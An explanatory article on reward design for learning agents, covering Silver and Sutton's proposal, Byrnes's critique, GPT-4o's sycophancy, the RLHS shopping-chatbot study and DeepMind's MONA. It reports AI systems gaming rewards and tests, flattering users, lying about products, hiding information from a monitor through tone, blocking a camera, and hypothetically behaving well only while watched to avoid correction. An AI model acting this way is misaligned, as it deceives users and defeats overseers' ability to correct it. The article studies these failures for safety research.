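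Silver and Sutton argue that adjusting the reward function in response to human feedback could make agents safer, since people could correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error. For example, if people showed concern about an agent told to maximise paperclip production, its reward function could change before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set one another targets and revise them when somebody games the system. They concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene.

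### Measurements as proxies

A measurement is only a proxy for what the user wants. Resting heart rate tends to fall as people get fitter, but some drugs lower it too. A student's exam results may improve because she has learned Spanish or because her tutor has taught her tricks for the exam. Different causes can produce the same heart rate or exam mark, so somebody has to know what the measurement was meant to indicate and notice when it no longer does.

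Steven Byrnes develops this into a much stronger objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He works full-time on what designers should write in a reinforcement learner's code to make it care about a particular thing. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents will surpass people by learning from experience, but he thinks their plan for controlling such agents would fail.

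Byrnes first argues that any reward of the kind they describe would give a sufficiently capable agent a reason to do something terrible. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise on pain of death. The designer could add a penalty for signs of distress, but the agent might then look for a way to suppress those signs. Adjusting the reward through feedback doesn't help if every version is dangerous. Byrnes imagines a reward with adjustable weights on 100 measurements and calls the possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the fitness example, an agent that can falsify the step count gains from doing so whenever steps have a positive weight.

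Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward by trial and error. This works well for current systems, but an agent that is good enough at planning will plan around its programmers' interventions as it would any other obstacle. He compares this to packing a lunch because you expect the cafeteria to be closed. Such an agent might behave well while people could still switch it off.

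Even a well-chosen reward may not determine what an agent wants. Agents usually choose plans using learned estimates of value, which can differ from the reward in new situations. For example, some people refuse an addictive drug that would feel rewarding because they have learned to value other things and don't want to become addicted. This is good for them, but it should worry a designer who relies on the reward function to determine an agent's aims.

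Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, where the two continued the argument. The original paper partly answers Byrnes's objection, since it says that people would show concern and the reward would change in response. Byrnes argues that people might have no reason for concern until it was too late. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a capable agent would reveal its faults while its designers could still correct them.

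Byrnes supports his first claim with examples but doesn't prove that every combination of measurements is dangerous. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because people are capable yet often kind, but he believes nobody has found it. His argument concerns agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He regards the language models of 2025 as different, because most of their behaviour comes from human text.

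### Flattery learned from ratings

Human judgement can also fail when a learner optimises for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

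The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI defended this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it found that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

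An extra signal can easily reverse a model's preferences. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the original reward and a flattering one scores 0.6, while 60% of users approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If the developer adds the approval rate to the original reward, the honest answer scores 1.4 and the flattering one 1.5, so training now favours flattery, even if no user asked for it.

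The users were reacting to answers they had received, but their ratings fit Silver and Sutton's description of grounded feedback only when the reaction is the consequence that matters, as when someone asks for a joke. If she asks whether to quit her job, she rates the answer before acting on it, so her approval is a prejudgement, a prediction that the advice will turn out well.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI had told them to look at tone and style but had not specifically asked about flattery. The company also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and the new version's good ratings persuaded it to release the model. The testers' vague unease turned out to be a better guide than those ratings.

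This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its product, and the episode was not a controlled experiment. The episode shows that user ratings can reward the wrong behaviour in practice, but not how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which suggests asking people for their judgement later.

### Judging after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge learns the outcome before judging. They trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them.

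A larger language model played the customer and also judged the chatbot. In the usual version of RLHF, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the second version, it was first shown whether the product met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because the language model also simulates the outcome, so no real purchase is needed.

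The researchers measured how well the customer had really done, which they call true utility. It was −1 if she bought something that didn't meet her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If the product did meet the requirement, her utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she required 8K resolution and the two televisions that had it cost $800 and $1,000, buying the more expensive one would give 0.8.

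As the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but this chatbot claimed that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none did. The false claim earns a better rating only while the customer believes it, so basing feedback on an outcome that the chatbot's claims can't change removes most of the reward for lying.

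Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the chatbots. Each person rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

| Result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
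| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings. A developer who had only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest one, even though people regretted its advice much less often.

The study supports Silver and Sutton's warning about prejudgement, but it doesn't support measurement over judgement. A judge still decided which service was better, and the improvement came from telling the judge more. The outcomes used in training were also simulated by another model, not measured. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation do less harm than mistakes in the customer's own predictions, because the simulation doesn't use what the chatbot told the customer about the product. The chatbot therefore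 can't improve the simulated outcome of a purchase by exaggerating.

Participants shopped for products that met requirements set by the researchers, and they found out within minutes whether a product was suitable. The consequences of health advice may take years to appear. A simulation could provide feedback sooner, but the quality of that feedback would depend on how accurately the simulator modelled health.

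### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers often train coding agents by running the agents' programs on a set of tests and rewarding the agent for each test the program passes. This is a measured consequence, since the program either produces the expected output or doesn't. But the tests cover only a few cases, so a program can check for those cases and return the expected outputs without solving the problem, much as the racing boat scored points by hitting targets without finishing the race.

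Deployed models have shown related faults. A reader commenting on Byrnes's 2025 post cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that developers might have to solve this problem before building much more capable systems. If so, the pressure to build useful products would also lead developers to create better safety tools. Byrnes agreed that o3 had been dishonest, but he thought the cause was a minor training fault that companies would soon correct without new ideas. Agents were still gaming their evaluations in 2026, so his prediction was too optimistic.

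Byrnes's longer-term worry doesn't depend on that forecast. Another reader pointed out that developers can fix such faults in the cases they test, but the faults can still return in more extreme cases. Byrnes expects the fixes to keep working, and companies to keep profiting from the results, until an agent is capable enough to hide what it is doing. Past successes would then be little evidence that the next fix will work.

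### Approval in place of the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to limit gaming that nobody can detect. Farquhar and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, as Silver did when he wrote his paper with Sutton, but they recommend nearly the opposite. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted overseer. MONA takes the later rewards out of the return and puts the overseer's forecast in their place, so the learner chooses a step to maximise:

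reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval of a step is an estimate of how much that step will help with the rest of the task. The learner can still carry out a long plan if the overseer understands how each step helps, but training doesn't encourage it to prepare for a later reward in ways the overseer doesn't understand. Knox and Stone made TAMER myopic mainly so that training by hand would work, while Farquhar and colleagues use the same design to restrain the learner.

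In their first experiment, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. If the task were to recognise prime numbers, the model could write ten tests that use only non-prime numbers. Every test would be correct, and a program that always answers "no" would pass them all.

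If correct tests earn 1 point and the program earns another for passing every test, this trick is worth 2 points. A model that writes varied tests and passes 60% of them gets 1.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours the trick. MONA gives the test-writing step 1 point in either case, so it provides no reason to make the tests easier.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did learn to write tests that were too simple. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on a better, held-out set. Both models had the same rewards for each step, and both had tried writing such tests during training. The overseer's approval didn't need to cover everything, since the overseer never considered how varied the tests were.

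In the second experiment, a model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application with the nationality removed, then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did.

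With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned the English applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on it.

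In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone, so the monitor evidently hadn't caused the hiding. The researchers think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped what it learned to do instead.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. The attempt ended once a camera detected a box going in. There were two boxes, so the agent could push one in front of the camera, put the other in the hole, and then score again with the first. The agent lost 0.01 points per step, so the trick raised its total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

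This experiment also varied the quality of the overseer's approval by adding random errors to approval based on perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour. With large errors, the one-step agent performed worse and needed to look further ahead to finish the task. Looking further ahead also made it more likely to find the trick, so the overseer's poor judgement created pressure to take more risk.

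The researchers designed all three experiments to make a particular kind of gaming possible, and the language-model experiments had only two steps. In the programming task, they also told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, to leave room for improvement. The results show how MONA removes an incentive, but they don't show how it would perform on long, realistic tasks.

### What MONA gives up

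The drawback of letting human judgement lead is clearest in the match between AlphaGo, Silver's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA learner would have had little chance of learning it. Silver and Sutton want learners to find such moves. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing them if the reward might be wrong, because people can't tell an excellent strategy they don't understand from a harmful one.

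MONA's designers still think a MONA learner could surpass people, because an overseer can judge plans she couldn't have made. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose faults developers could usually detect and correct. Byrnes considers MONA too restrictive. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad news.

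MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. A flattering answer gets a thumbs-up immediately, so a model trained with MONA could have become as sycophantic as GPT-4o. The programming model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues recommend dividing the task into steps that an overseer can judge accurately and using other methods to catch gaming within a step.

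They also warn against the kind of feedback that worked for Liang and colleagues. In a version of the loan experiment, they based approval on an outcome. A summary earned approval if a fixed copy of the model read it and made the correct decision. The learner soon went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because the copy responded to it. The learner had no later rewards to plan for, but the approval itself now depended on whether the trick worked.

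The two findings are compatible. In the shop, the judge could see from the outcome exactly what the chatbot had lied about. In the loan task, the outcome showed only whether the decision was correct, not whether it followed the rule against using nationality. Hindsight seems to help if the judge can recognise a bad result, and to do harm if the result looks good because it omits something that matters. Nobody in these studies tried both methods on the same tasks, which would test this explanation better.

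### Disagreements about facts and goals

Experiments could settle some of the dispute. Silver and Sutton agree with Farquhar and colleagues that an overseer's understanding limits what a learner can discover. How much the learner loses depends on how often the best strategy looks bad to an expert, which must vary between fields. Developers could estimate this loss by training one learner on experts' approval and another on outcomes, then comparing them on results that neither could game.

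Silver and Sutton hope that people would notice a badly chosen reward in time to correct it, which is also a question of fact. Researchers can measure how often developers catch such faults in present systems, but they can't easily use the results to predict what would happen with the agents Byrnes has in mind, because he expects those agents to behave well when observed.

Evidence alone can't determine how much capability to give up for safety. Two developers could agree on the chance that an unfamiliar strategy is harmful and still disagree about whether to allow it, for example if one is working on a new drug for a fatal disease and the other on software that controls a power station.

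Someone also has to decide whose interests the measurements should serve. Liang and colleagues defined utility by the customer's requirement and the price she paid. A shopkeeper might prefer to count sales, and would then rate the lying chatbot highly until customers started returning their televisions. Silver and Sutton would let the user choose the goal, but a user who asks for more profit may get it in ways that harm other people, who have no way to give the system feedback.

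The loan experiment is the clearest case of a disagreement about goals. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, so a lender who cared only about measured results would have wanted the model to use it. The rule against using nationality came from a judgement about how to treat applicants. More data on past loans would only have given such a lender more reason to break that rule.
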